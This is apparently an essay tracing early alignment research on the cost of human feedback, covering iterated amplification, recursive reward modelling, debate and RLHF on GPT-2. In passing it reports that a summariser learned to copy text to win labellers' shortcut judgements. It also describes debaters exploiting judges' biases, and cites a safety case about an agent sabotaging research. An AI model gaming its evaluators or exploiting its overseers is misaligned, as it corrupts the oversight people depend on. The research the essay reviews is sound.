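Christiano and colleagues expected H′ to need much less data than an agent that learns the whole task, because H′ learns only how to split a question and combine the replies. But H must keep supplying examples throughout training, because H′ has to predict how H would respond to X's replies, and those replies change as X improves. The 2017 reward model needed new comparisons for a similar reason.

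### Five puzzles, with a program as the expert

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles. One of them uses a permutation σ, a rule that rearranges up to 64 items, so that σ(x) is the place where item x goes. The agent has to find where an item ends up after many rearrangements. For thirteen of them, the expert uses

σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x)))

The expert asks X where the item lands after six rearrangements, then asks where an item in that place lands after six more, and looks up the last step. The expert needs to know only this halving rule, while X has to learn to give the result of all thirteen steps at once.

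| Puzzle | What the agent must find | Calls to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after up to 63 rearrangements | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined by a chain of other variables | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label shared by all points connected to a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
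| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on correct answers. It needed tens of millions of examples, which they called "a prohibitive cost" if an expert had to provide them. Even the shortest-path puzzle, with 24,000 calls to the expert, used at least 400 times fewer. Iterated amplification reduced the expert's work but took modestly more training steps and about twice as much computing per question.

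However, the expert, H, was a program. Christiano and colleagues hand-coded the rule for splitting each puzzle, so the experiments involved no fatigue, misread replies or disagreement between experts. They acknowledged that the experiments didn't show whether people can break up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways people would do it. They expected realistic tasks to need far more examples, and thought modelling the expert might require "a high-quality language model".

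If a person spent a minute on each call, the 24,000 calls for the shortest-path puzzle would take 400 hours. At an hour each, which is more likely for questions about a transit system, they would take 12 working years. The method therefore still needs human time for labels, but it requires people to be able to ask useful questions about an answer instead of judging it.

It also passes on mistakes. If an expert relies on two replies that are each 99% likely to be right, both will be right only about 98% of the time. In the experiments, H′ with help from X was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than X was at the level below. The puzzles had few levels and the researchers could check the answers, but neither would be true of economic policy.

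### Recursive reward modelling and a $50 million estimate

A month later Leike, Krueger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which describes a version that keeps the person as a judge. It starts from the 2017 method of training an agent on a learned reward. When an agent's work becomes too hard for the person to judge, another agent, trained in the same way on an easier task, helps the person judge it. They call this recursive reward modelling and describe it as a form of iterated amplification.

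"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) gives the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Someone would have to read a whole novel to score it. A helper agent could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, all of which are easier than writing a novel. If reading a novel takes ten hours and the reward model needs 5,500 labels, as many as were used for an Atari game in 2017, the reading would take 55,000 hours. If the helper's notes cut the reading to 20 minutes a novel, the total would be about 1,800 hours, plus the time needed to train the helper.

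Recursive reward modelling assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues concede that this fails for a yes-or-no question, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it, but they think it holds if the agent must also explain its answer. The person judging must also ask about everything that matters. If no helper checks whether the novel copies someone else's, the next agent is free to copy. They leave open whether the helpers' mistakes would grow from one level to the next.

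"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) puts the amount of feedback first on its list of five challenges. With unlimited labels of the right kind, a large enough model could learn any reward function, if necessary by memorising it. In practice, the model has to generalise from the labels that developers can collect "within a realistic budget". The paper suggests that agents with broad abilities might need fewer labels, because they might already have concepts such as fairness and cooperation, and people would only have to point to the right ones. But it also warns that even a large number of labels might not be enough, since image classifiers make strange errors that no person would make.

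Leike and colleagues list six ways to reduce the number of labels needed or get more out of them. For example, people can give feedback while the agent trains, especially if the agent helps decide when it needs feedback. They can judge at several levels, commenting on the spelling of a sentence and separately on the plot. They can also explain what they want in ordinary language. A model that estimates its own uncertainty can select the most informative cases for people to label, and a model whose design suits the problem can learn more from each label.

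The remaining suggestion was to use what people had already written and filmed, either by training on it without labels or by paying people to annotate it. A footnote estimates that annotating every film over 40 minutes long on the Internet Movie Database would cost about $50 million. The films total about 500,000 hours, and the estimate assumes that annotation takes ten times as long as watching and costs $10 an hour.

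This is more than a million times the $36 estimated for the labels in one Atari run, but a large company could pay it. The figure is a rough guide to the cost of alignment, since nobody had shown that annotated films teach an agent what people want. The other remedies were also untested at this scale, and choosing clips by the reward model's uncertainty had not helped in Atari games. Leike and colleagues warned that searching for inputs that the reward model scores wrongly, which they recommended for safety, might push the number of labels "beyond affordable limits".

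### Debate, and how a judge can check what they can't work out

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. Two copies of an agent answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and the game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

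They use an example about prime numbers to explain how a judge can settle a question without being able to answer it. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 82,026 primes below 1,048,576, when there are 82,025. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two figures have to add up to her total. At least one of them is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge has done 20 additions and now only has to check whether that one number is prime, instead of checking a million numbers.

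In the mathematical version of debate, a judge who can check only simple steps can settle any question in a very large class, called PSPACE, if both debaters play perfectly. The theory shifted the burden from the judge, who had been the bottleneck, to the debaters. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, later pointed out that the honest debater in this version may need an exponential number of steps of computation. That is unrealistic for any question of interesting size, so they designed debates in which an honest debater needs far fewer.

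The first experiment used no people. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Irving and colleagues had an honest player and a liar each name a digit and take turns revealing pixels, three each. The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar didn't. Neither player could lie about a pixel, so the experiment showed that well-chosen evidence helps a weak judge, but not that people can recognise a misleading argument made in words.

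### How many judges, and how good

Irving and colleagues gave no estimate of how many debates people would have to judge. They wrote that "human time is expensive" and proposed the 2017 solution, a model that predicts the human verdict and judges most debates. They expected this model to need less data than the debaters because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Developers could check the model by comparing its verdict with a person's on the same debate.

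Even so, "AI safety via debate" warned that debate might need too much human feedback to compete. An agent trained in simulation gets feedback as fast as the computer runs, and a developer who cared less about safety could skip the human judges. Debating actions requires even more judgments because each action gets its own debate, so if a task takes a hundred actions, the judge or the model has to decide a hundred debates per attempt.

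Irving and colleagues had more to say about the quality of the judges. People tend to accept an argument when they already agree with its conclusion, so a debater might win by telling the judge something false that the judge already believes. Their suggested remedies included better instructions, training, giving more weight to better judges, and a majority vote.

Taking a majority vote requires several labels per question and helps only if most judges are better than chance. Five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time reach the right majority verdict about 68% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, and paying for more judges would lower that figure further.

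*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an article by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, argues that debate might work only if the judge is above some threshold of ability. Above it, honest debaters can correct the judge's biases and point out facts the judge would have missed. Below it, debaters learn to exploit those biases, and the verdicts get worse. Irving and Askell describe the threshold as an intuition. Nobody knew where it lay or whether ordinary people were above it.

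They agreed that people are "slow and expensive relative to computers on many tasks", and suggested supplementing human answers with books and text from the internet. A system could learn how the world works from the text, and people would only have to show it which patterns are good. Christiano had hoped in *AI control on the cheap* that agents could learn from unlabelled experience in the same way.

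However, most of their concerns would remain even if labels were free. People give quick, biased answers to questions that need careful thought. They may lack the medical and legal knowledge to say whether an injury was malpractice, and some questions need more kinds of expertise than one person has. The right answer may also depend on local custom. People can also differ widely in how well they answer, and can still disagree once all errors are removed.

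Irving and Askell therefore wanted experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge, so researchers could find out which judges and instructions work without waiting for better language models. They called for psychologists, economists and other social scientists, since most safety researchers had no training in such experiments. In this plan, the scarce resource was knowledge about human judgement, which had to be gathered through a modest number of careful experiments and couldn't be bought in bulk from a labelling company.

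Debate remains a proposal. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) describes what would be needed to argue, using debate, that an AI agent won't sabotage research at the company that developed it. The argument depends on developers continuing to train the agent after deployment so that it stays honest, and on solving research problems that are still open.

### How "scalable oversight" changed its meaning

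These proposals changed what researchers meant by scaling oversight. In November 2018, Leike and colleagues still used "scalable oversight" in its 2016 sense, describing it as "how to train an RL agent with sparse human feedback". They considered this a narrower version of their own problem.

Their own aim was to reach "domains that are too complex for humans to evaluate directly". They called a method scalable if it keeps working when agents become better than people at a wide range of tasks. In 2016 scaling had meant training on more episodes per label, but by late 2018 it meant handling more capable agents. The meaning of "scalable oversight" later shifted in the same way, and the phrase came to refer mostly to methods such as debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise write that tasks can become "too complicated for humans to judge directly".

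The problem of scarce feedback overlaps with the problem of tasks people cannot judge, because an assistant that helps people judge work they could not judge alone can also save them time on work they could. In Leike and colleagues' example of a novel, anyone who reads the book can judge it, and the helper mainly saves time. ALBA had already combined the two aims in 2016, but the emphasis later changed. Christiano's early posts treat the number of labels as a threat to the whole enterprise, while the 2018 papers deal with it in a paragraph or two, usually by proposing a model of the judge.

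### Comparisons for a language model

All of these methods need people and machines to talk to each other. Within a year of the amplification paper, a group at OpenAI that included Christiano, Irving and Amodei had applied the 2017 method to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started with a version of GPT-2, a network trained on a large collection of web pages to continue text.

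The model had four tasks. In two, it continued a book excerpt, either in a positive, happy tone or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarised Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Freelancers hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. Showing four at a time spread the effort of reading the original text over more outputs.

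The reward model gives each output a number r, and predicts that the labeller will pick output b with probability

P(b) = e^r(b) / (e^r(0) + e^r(1) + e^r(2) + e^r(3))

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) extends the 2017 formula from two clips to four outputs. If one output scores 1 and the others score 0, the reward model gives it a 48% chance of being the one a person prefers. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write text that scores well.

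On its own, this would soon produce gibberish that the reward model happened to overrate. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2:

R = r − β · log(π / ρ)

Here π is the probability that the adjusted model gives to the text, ρ is the probability under the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For news summaries β was 0.1, so a summary that had become a hundred times more likely lost about 0.46 points. The penalty also reduced the number of labels needed, because it kept the model close to GPT-2, which could already write coherent English and keep to the subject.

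### 5,000 labels for style, 60,000 for summaries

The style tasks needed very little feedback. With 5,000 labels, people preferred the adjusted model's text to the original's 88% of the time for positive tone and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 labels gave almost no improvement. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model with feedback from a program that had learned to recognise positive product reviews. People preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels 77% of the time, so those labels were a better guide to "positive and happy" than the program was.

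"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) used up to 60,000 labels for summaries, about eleven times as many as an Atari run. A post and four summaries could come to about 600 words, which take about two and a half minutes to read. At that rate, 60,000 labels would take 2,500 hours, compared with an estimated five hours for an Atari game. Paying for those 2,500 hours at the US minimum wage would cost about $18,000.

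People judged text while the model trained. The group planned to collect labels quickly at first and then more slowly, so that by halfway through training it would have three quarters of the labels not in the starting batch. Training paused if the labellers fell behind, and the group retrained the reward model 19 times.

Continuous labelling, which collects labels on the model's latest text during training, mattered for summaries but not for style, where a single batch of labels on the original GPT-2's output worked equally well. In the detailed results, people preferred the summaries from continuous labelling 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues warned that the gap on an automatic measure of summary quality might be mostly noise, since runs varied and repeating them with people was expensive. Style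 may have needed no fresh labels because GPT-2 had already learned much about tone, and training only had to bring it out.

The same experiments don't clearly show how much the extra labels helped. On Reddit posts, people preferred the model trained on 60,000 labels to the one trained on 15,000 79% of the time, but to the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. On news articles, the 60,000-label model beat the 30,000-label model and narrowly lost to the 15,000-label one. If the number of labels had been the main limit, the results should have improved more steadily.

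### What the labellers rewarded

People preferred the 60,000-label model's summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying and looked at what the model was doing.

The summarization model mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. It skipped greetings and other introductory text, but labellers still slightly preferred a method that simply output the first three sentences.

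The copied summaries were mostly accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each set, 26 of the Reddit ones and 29 of the news ones contained only statements that the original supported. Only 8 and 19 did for a model trained to imitate human summaries, because it paraphrased badly and mixed up names. The researchers told labellers to mark down inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so a model that copied produced what the labellers had been told to prefer.

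This doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to good summaries by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some of them mainly checked whether a summary repeated the text word for word, which takes a few seconds, while checking a paraphrase takes much longer. A labeller who did this could work fast and give consistent answers. More labels of this kind would have taught the model to copy more reliably. The Atari contractors who marked down every death had caused a similar problem.

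### The price of a good label

Ziegler and colleagues measured how often two people picked the same output as the best of four, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. Two of the researchers agreed about 60% of the time. On questions about tone, two labellers agreed 38% of the time, and a researcher and a labeller agreed 44% of the time. On Reddit summaries, the figures were 46% and 38%. So labellers agreed with each other about summaries more often than with the researchers, as they would if they were using the same shortcut.

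Averaging more labels can reduce random disagreement, but Ziegler and colleagues thought some difficulty would remain. A summary can be accurate and dull, or lively and slightly wrong, and two careful people may weigh these faults differently. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people to describe a problem with a summary or to correct it. Two people who disagree about the worst fault may still agree that each has found a real one. These labels take longer to give, but they are clearer.

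They had asked for ratings from 1 to 10 in an earlier version. The ratings drifted as the model changed and labellers got used to better text, as Christiano had predicted in *Efficient feedback*. Ratings also made bad labellers harder to catch, because someone who answered mostly 7 or 8 could pass the checks.

The totals leave out the labour of finding good workers. Scale mixed questions with known answers into the work and dropped freelancers who did badly on them, along with their labels. For a short run, this could easily take more effort than producing the labels that the group used. The 5,000 style labels therefore understate the human work, though a developer could spread the effort of finding good workers over several projects.

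Collecting labels during training made their quality harder to check. Scale had to return answers quickly, and by the time it identified a bad worker, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's labels. A fault in any part of the system could also stop the whole run. In one run, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty for drifting from the original GPT-2. The instructions told labellers to reject sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep, and the labellers could not stop the run.

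Ziegler and colleagues still assumed that "human data is expensive so the total volume will be low", and gave this as a reason that retraining the reward model from scratch would remain practical. But they said their experiments were limited by data quality, which continuous collection had made worse. In future work they planned to collect labels in batches, keeping the reward model fixed while the language model trained and then having people judge its new output. This would give Scale time to check the labels between batches.

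## Which assumptions the early texts stated and which they left unsaid

When Ziegler and colleagues wrote in 2019 that human data is expensive, AI safety researchers had been saying much the same for four years. A research plan based on that claim needs further assumptions about who can judge, what a learner already knows, and how much a developer can spend. Researchers stated some of these assumptions, but others become apparent only when a reader tries to reconstruct the argument without them.

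An assumption counts as stated if it appears in the text, and as implicit if it doesn't appear but the argument depends on it. For example, suppose a researcher writes that her project is impossible because it needs a million labels at ten cents each. She has stated the quantity and the price, but her conclusion also depends on the implicit assumption that her budget is below $100,000.

An author didn't assume a claim if the text never states it and the argument works without it, even if the claim seems natural to someone reading years later.

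### Five claims with a sentence behind them

| Claim | Nearest sentence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement costs far more than an agent's experience | "Agent-environment interactions are often radically cheaper than human interaction" | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 |
| A slow, reliable evaluation exists | The designer can evaluate the objective, but "it is too expensive to do so frequently" | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 |
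| Labels must concern what the system does now | Feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically" | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 |
| Research on learning from few labels will advance anyway | It would "likely be useful for reinforcement learning, independent of its relevance to safety" | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 |
| Most useful tasks have no programmed reward | "most useful tasks don't have an algorithmic training signal" | Christiano and colleagues, 2018 |

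The claim about the price of feedback is the most secure, and it held up throughout the period, but Christiano's conclusion from it changed. In *Efficient feedback* he wrote that the cost "may be a long-term obstacle" to using methods that need a lot of feedback, and "certainly seems to be" an obstacle to experimenting with them. By June 2017 he had run the experiments, and the labels had cost about as much as the computing.

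*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes reliable evaluation part of the definition of scalable oversight. It attributes the harm to "bad extrapolations from limited samples", so more samples would always help. This definition excludes tasks that nobody can evaluate correctly, and the paper doesn't claim that it covers every task. Christiano and Amodei, who both worked on the paper, wrote about the excluded tasks in October 2018, when they proposed iterated amplification.

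The 2017 paper states its claim about current behaviour "in general", but the experiments behind it covered only games and simulated robots. A year earlier Amodei and colleagues, again including Christiano, had listed a fixed reward model as a possible protection, because the agent can't influence a model that developers train beforehand and then leave alone. They noted that developers can no longer correct such a model either, and in the 2017 experiments that drawback turned out to be serious. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues found that a single early batch of labels was enough to teach a language model a style, though apparently not to teach it to summarize. The evidence by then suggested that the need for fresh labels depends on the task.

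The fourth claim is the weakest of the five. If a technique is useful outside safety, other people have a reason to work on it, but they may still not succeed. Christiano was less confident than the sentence in the table suggests. He thought existing techniques weren't good enough for his purposes and that more research was "probably needed". He expected other people to supply the learner, and in his slides (Christiano, 2017) he wrote ALBA as a short computer program whose first line imports reinforcement learning from a library named "capabilities". But his list of problems still to solve includes semi-supervised learning.

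The claim about programmed rewards grew stronger without new evidence. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues wrote that "many tasks" have goals that are hard to specify, and in 2018 this became "most useful tasks", though nobody had counted them. Much ordinary work can be scored only partly by a program. A program can check whether software passes its tests, for instance, but a person has to judge whether anyone else could maintain it. The argument for human feedback requires only some important tasks on which developers would otherwise train a system against a bad proxy.

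### *Unsupervised learning and AI control*

How many labels a system needs depends heavily on what it already knows. A learner that has a good idea of what people like may need only a few labels to find out which of its ideas applies, while one that knows nothing has to learn everything from the labels. The experiments of the period could give the impression that researchers expected learners to always start with no such knowledge.

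Christiano addressed the question directly in *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, an undated post that his blog lists two places after *Efficient feedback*. He used "reinforcement learning" broadly, for any system that optimises an objective defined by outside feedback, such as a game score or the correct label for a photograph. Such systems dominated machine learning, but many researchers expected unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labels, to take over. Christiano quoted the deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun, who had written the year before that everyone in the field agreed on this.

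He granted that the change would be good news for alignment. If a system could extract robust concepts from unlabelled data, people might use those concepts to tell it what they want. It could then pursue what they want instead of the approximation that a system trained on feedback pursues.

He advised researchers not to count on a system discovering the same concepts people use, precisely enough and in the right format for people to give commands with them. He advised them to assume instead that developers can train systems to be good at specific tasks on which they can give feedback, and to avoid strong assumptions about the concepts inside those systems. His framework still had room for some of what people call unsupervised learning, such as better prediction and semi-supervised learning, because he considered these quite similar to supervised learning for alignment purposes.

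He reasoned in part that nobody knew what future unsupervised learning would look like. Specific guesses were likely to be wrong, and the guesses he had heard were vague and therefore hard to check. The best available model of the future technique was current unsupervised learning, which amounted to good prediction plus semi-supervised learning.

He also argued for working on existing techniques, because researchers understand them better and can run experiments on them, and because the results will matter most if alignment becomes urgent surprisingly soon. Researchers can turn to unsupervised learning as it matures.

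Finally, he expected learning from feedback to stay relevant even if unsupervised learning came to dominate, perhaps as one tool among several or as part of a larger system. Some unsupervised methods already consisted of reinforcement learners with cleverly designed objectives. Others used unlabelled data to build useful representations, then needed "supervised fine-tuning" to get useful behaviour from them. OpenAI's 2019 work with GPT-2 fits that last description.

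Christiano illustrated the difference with a system that learns which scenes contain people. If developers train it to reproduce human labels, he expected more sophisticated systems to converge on those labels. For example (not one of Christiano's), if labellers mistake a mannequin for a person, a better learner will predict that mistake more reliably. Until researchers had learned more, Christiano recommended against assuming that an unsupervised system would instead learn which scenes really contain people, and so be right even where the labeller is wrong. The difference matters more for messier concepts, such as "good" or what a particular user wants. It is fairly clear what a label-predicting system will do with those concepts, but not at all clear what an unsupervised system would do.

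Christiano spent much of the post qualifying his advice. He called it "a methodological claim" about how to do useful research at the time, not a strong prediction. He expected significant advances in unsupervised learning before alignment became a serious problem. He thought this prospect should make people more optimistic, but that a modest change in optimism wouldn't much alter what they ought to do. He also assumed that future systems would eventually make "superhumanly efficient use of data", and might learn the meaning of a new word quickly or do a task without any examples.

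Hardly anyone else seemed to be planning for the same case. The AI researchers Christiano talked to strongly expected progress in unsupervised learning to remove many of the concerns, by letting systems understand and follow instructions in ordinary language. He called this "a very reasonable hypothesis" but wasn't persuaded that it was much more likely than not. Most MIRI researchers seemed to believe that unsupervised learning would not solve these problems by default. They were working on what they thought was missing, such as how to find a human concept inside a system's own model of the world. Christiano had the impression, which he marked as unconfirmed, that most of them thought people were probably doomed if AI stayed with the reinforcement learning of the day.

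### Whether he chose the harder case

The post shows that Christiano knew future learners might begin with human concepts, and it gives his reasons for not depending on this. He explicitly chose the harder case, which is sensible for a safety method because one that works when the system doesn't share our concepts should also work when it does.

But the case he chose is harder only in that he declined to assume the system's concepts would match people's. He wrote that the system would learn quickly. If systems will one day use data with superhuman efficiency, they should need few labels, and the cost of feedback should become less of a problem. This is in tension with the "long-term obstacle" of *Efficient feedback*. The two can be reconciled, although neither post does so. A developer may still have to check for rare failures that a handful of labels would miss, or may need alignment methods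 before the efficient learners arrive.

Christiano's point about fine-tuning has the same gap. If unlabelled data builds the representations and feedback only elicits behaviour from them, then the amount of feedback required depends on how good the representations are. He concluded that feedback would stay relevant but didn't ask how much would be needed.

Preparing for a learner that needs many labels also takes more research effort than preparing for one with alien concepts. A year spent making ten labels as effective as a thousand is partly wasted if the next generation of systems needs only ten.

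There are other signs that the period's writers didn't expect learners to start with no knowledge. In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues considered an agent that wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. They observed that very little prior knowledge is enough to see that the book is safer. They suggested that an agent could learn on one task that people dislike side effects and apply this to the next, because knocking over furniture is probably bad whether the robot is painting or cleaning. They also suggested starting an agent off with the belief that a random change to its surroundings is more likely to be bad than good. All of these ideas give the agent some knowledge of what people want before anyone labels its behaviour on the task.

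The experiments, by contrast, started with random behavior. In 2017 people first compared clips of an untrained agent acting at random, and in 2018 the agent X began by answering questions at random. These are descriptions of what the researchers built. Neither paper contains the claim that a useful system would have to start the same way, and the central arguments don't need it. The estimates of how much feedback such a system would need do depend on it, however, because the figure of 5,500 labels for an Atari game is for a network that had never seen a game.

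### Labels in proportion to training

Four further claims have no sentence behind them. One is that the number of labels needed rises with the length of training.

When a person's judgement serves directly as the reward, the amount of human feedback needed grows, by definition, in proportion to the amount of training. Christiano and colleagues rejected that method in 2017 as "prohibitively expensive". In their own method, feedback did not grow in proportion to training, because they slowed the labelling as training went on.

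On their Atari schedule, the labels collected by step T, after the first 500, grow in proportion to

log(1 + T / 5 million)

The actual run of 50 million steps used 5,500 labels. Under the same rule, a run of 100 million steps would have used about 6,850, and one of 500 million about 10,100, which is less than twice as many labels for ten times as much play. Nobody ran the longer experiments, so it isn't certain that the agents would have kept improving with so few labels.

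The texts on fresh feedback don't rely on the proportion either. In *Efficient feedback* Christiano asked for new labels because the system's answers change, which happens slowly once the system has nearly finished learning. In *AI control on the cheap* he denied the proportion outright and hoped that feedback would add only a fixed cost. The early writers therefore did not assert the proportion, though a reader of the phrase "prohibitively expensive" could easily think they did.

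### Any adult will do

The early texts partly stated the assumption that anyone can label, so that a label costs whatever the labeller's time costs. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues listed teaching by "non-expert users" among their aims, and their contractors had no special skill. The assumption was reasonable for Atari games.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) leaves an assumption unstated when it moves from the cost of one run to the direction of research. It says that researchers were "already hitting diminishing returns" on reducing the number of labels, because computing cost about as much as "non-expert feedback". This general conclusion assumes that non-experts can judge the task, but the paper doesn't limit it to such tasks. If the judge had to be a lawyer at $200 an hour, the same five hours of feedback would cost $1,000, compared with $25 for computing,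 and cutting the labels to a tenth would save $900.

In the cleaning example of *Concrete Problems*, feedback takes the user's time, and nobody else could be paid to provide it, because only the owner of a phone can report it missing. *Concrete Problems* doesn't mention this, though it makes the example a better case of scarcity than a high hourly rate would.

Other writers were already more concerned with what a judge is able to judge. Taylor et al. (2016), a research agenda from MIRI, asked how to train systems to act in ways "more amenable to meaningful assessment by intelligent overseers", but not how much each judgement would cost. In the 2018 amplification paper, the person is an expert throughout, and in 2019 Irving and Askell made the differences between judges their main subject. The clearest change of mind in the period, although no one announced it, was about the labeller's skill.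 The 2017 paper treated it as a convenience, and two years later researchers who had worked alongside the 2017 team at OpenAI were studying it.

### Budgets the size of a grant

In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano took the cost of current experiments as evidence of a long-run obstacle. This inference depends on the unstated assumption that whatever stops a grant-funded researcher will also stop a company with a product.

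Only one of his inferences depends on the assumption of small budgets. When he wrote that society could cope with aligned AI costing 10% more, he was comparing two developers with the same budget, so the percentage matters as much at $1 billion as at $10 million. This assumption was also the first to be dropped. In November 2018 Leike and colleagues included their $50 million film project in a list of practical suggestions, though they still worried about budgets.

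### A judge has to learn from labels on the task

The last unstated assumption is that a model can replace a human judge only after training on human labels for that task. Every reward model of the period learned that way, from those trained on Knox and Stone's keypresses to those trained on judgments of summaries in 2019.

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues described three ways to convey a goal to an agent: a programmer can write a reward function, a person can demonstrate the task, or a person can give feedback on the agent's behaviour. They did not consider a model that could read a description of the task and judge the agent's behaviour from that, although their contractors made such judgments after a short description and a few minutes of play. A model that could do the same with that description would have made most of the 5,500 labels unnecessary.

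In 2017 no machine could follow instructions in ordinary language well enough to give feedback in place of a person, and this was perhaps too obvious to write down. The AI researchers in Christiano's post did expect systems that could follow such instructions, but he had decided not to rely on them.

The proposals for harder tasks loosen the assumption. In the contract example for ALBA, nobody has to label whole contracts, and in hierarchical reinforcement learning nobody scores the sub-agents' small steps. All the authors still assumed that training must ultimately depend on some labels from people.

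One forecast from 2018 depends on the stronger version. Christiano and colleagues expected that H′, their imitation of the expert, would need a "much larger" number of examples "for realistic tasks", where imitating the expert might require a good language model. This follows if H′ has to learn English from the expert. If H′ can learn English beforehand from other text, the expert only has to teach it how to split questions, and the number might not grow much. They could also have meant that real questions are messier and take more examples even for a fluent model. But they gave the need for a language model as the reason for needing more data, which suggests they expected H′ to learn language from the expert's examples.

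### Who thought feedback was too expensive

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, from January 2023, Christiano attributed the concern about scarce labels more to other researchers than to himself. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of the 2017 paper. Before 2017, he wrote, most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many in alignment, thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical for "more boring reasons" than the ones that worried him, so they took no interest in what might go wrong if it worked. He ran the experiments partly to get past that objection.

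Christiano added that much earlier alignment research addresses problems that RLHF would solve anyway, and that a lot of it "is only necessary if RLHF is prohibitively sample-inefficient". If he is right, researchers who never discussed labels implicitly assumed that labels would be scarce. They looked for ways to write down human values or to keep an agent's effects on the world small, and this work is less useful if developers can afford to have people judge what the agent does. Christiano named no authors in that passage, and someone working on those problems could reply that human judgement is too unreliable to depend on, however many labels are available.

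A six-year-old recollection is weak evidence of what other people thought, especially when it comes from someone defending his own project, but the 2017 paper gives this one some support. Christiano and colleagues claimed to offer "the first evidence" that learning from preferences could scale up economically to modern systems, and authors seldom stress what their readers already accept.

### The objection from hindsight

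One objection to this analysis is that a reader who knows how language models turned out will find a missing premise wherever the later history differs from the plan. Every text also leaves a great deal unsaid. The 2017 texts, for example, didn't state that electricity would stay cheap, and nobody considers that assumption worth discussing.

Because the test requires naming a step that fails, it rules out some of this, but not all. A starting point that researchers chose to keep an experiment manageable can read the same as something they believed, so telling the two apart requires evidence from the time.

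Some early papers state their simplifications. The amplification paper by Christiano and colleagues does so in a section headed "Simplifications", which says that a program stood in for the expert. Because the paper discloses this, it shouldn't be read as a claim about real experts. The section also gives a less obvious simplification, that the initial set of questions was broad enough to include every subquestion the expert would ask. A developer with real questions would have to arrange this. The section doesn't mention the agent's random starting point, but a list like this is never complete, so the omission proves little.

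A text can also give the reason for its setup. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues hid the end of each game and explained that the hints it gives could confound an attempt to measure learning from preferences alone. This suggests they knew an agent would normally have that information, and it is strong evidence that the learner's lack of prior knowledge was a simplification.

According to Christiano, he at first considered having a program supply the feedback in the 2017 project, until Amodei, his manager, convinced him that real people would be more compelling. In the middle of that year, Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, helped him try the method on language models of an older design, but the results didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano still meant to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018, and Irving's team completed one in 2019. This continued interest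 in models already trained on a lot of text is further evidence that the researchers didn't believe learners must begin from nothing. These dates also come from a 2023 source, but the 2019 paper confirms that the effort led to a language-model version.

An assumption is more likely to be a belief than a simplification when it appears in a forecast rather than in the description of an experiment. Forecasts are meant to describe what happens once the simplifications are gone. "Much larger for realistic tasks" is about the future, as are the remark on diminishing returns and Christiano's inference from his own budget to everyone's. The assumptions about the labeller's skill, the size of the budget and the judge that must learn from labels on the task were therefore probably unstated beliefs, each in a particular passage. The third is the least certain, because it depends on how one reads a single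 sentence.

A text's silence about an assumption means little if nobody in the field wrote assumptions down, but at least one researcher did. In a talk at the 2016 EA Global conference, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a MIRI researcher listed three assumptions behind MIRI's machine-learning agenda: future systems will resemble more powerful versions of present ones, general AI is likely within a couple of decades, and it is a good idea to build systems that pursue limited tasks. The speaker wasn't confident that all three were true. None of them concerns the price of a human judgement or how many judgements a system would need.

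## 2020 to 2026: how the assumptions held up when language models were trained

Ziegler and colleagues had traced their model's copying to poor labels. In 2020 an overlapping group at OpenAI tried summarisation again, using larger models and training its own labellers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 human choices, each between two summaries of the same Reddit post.

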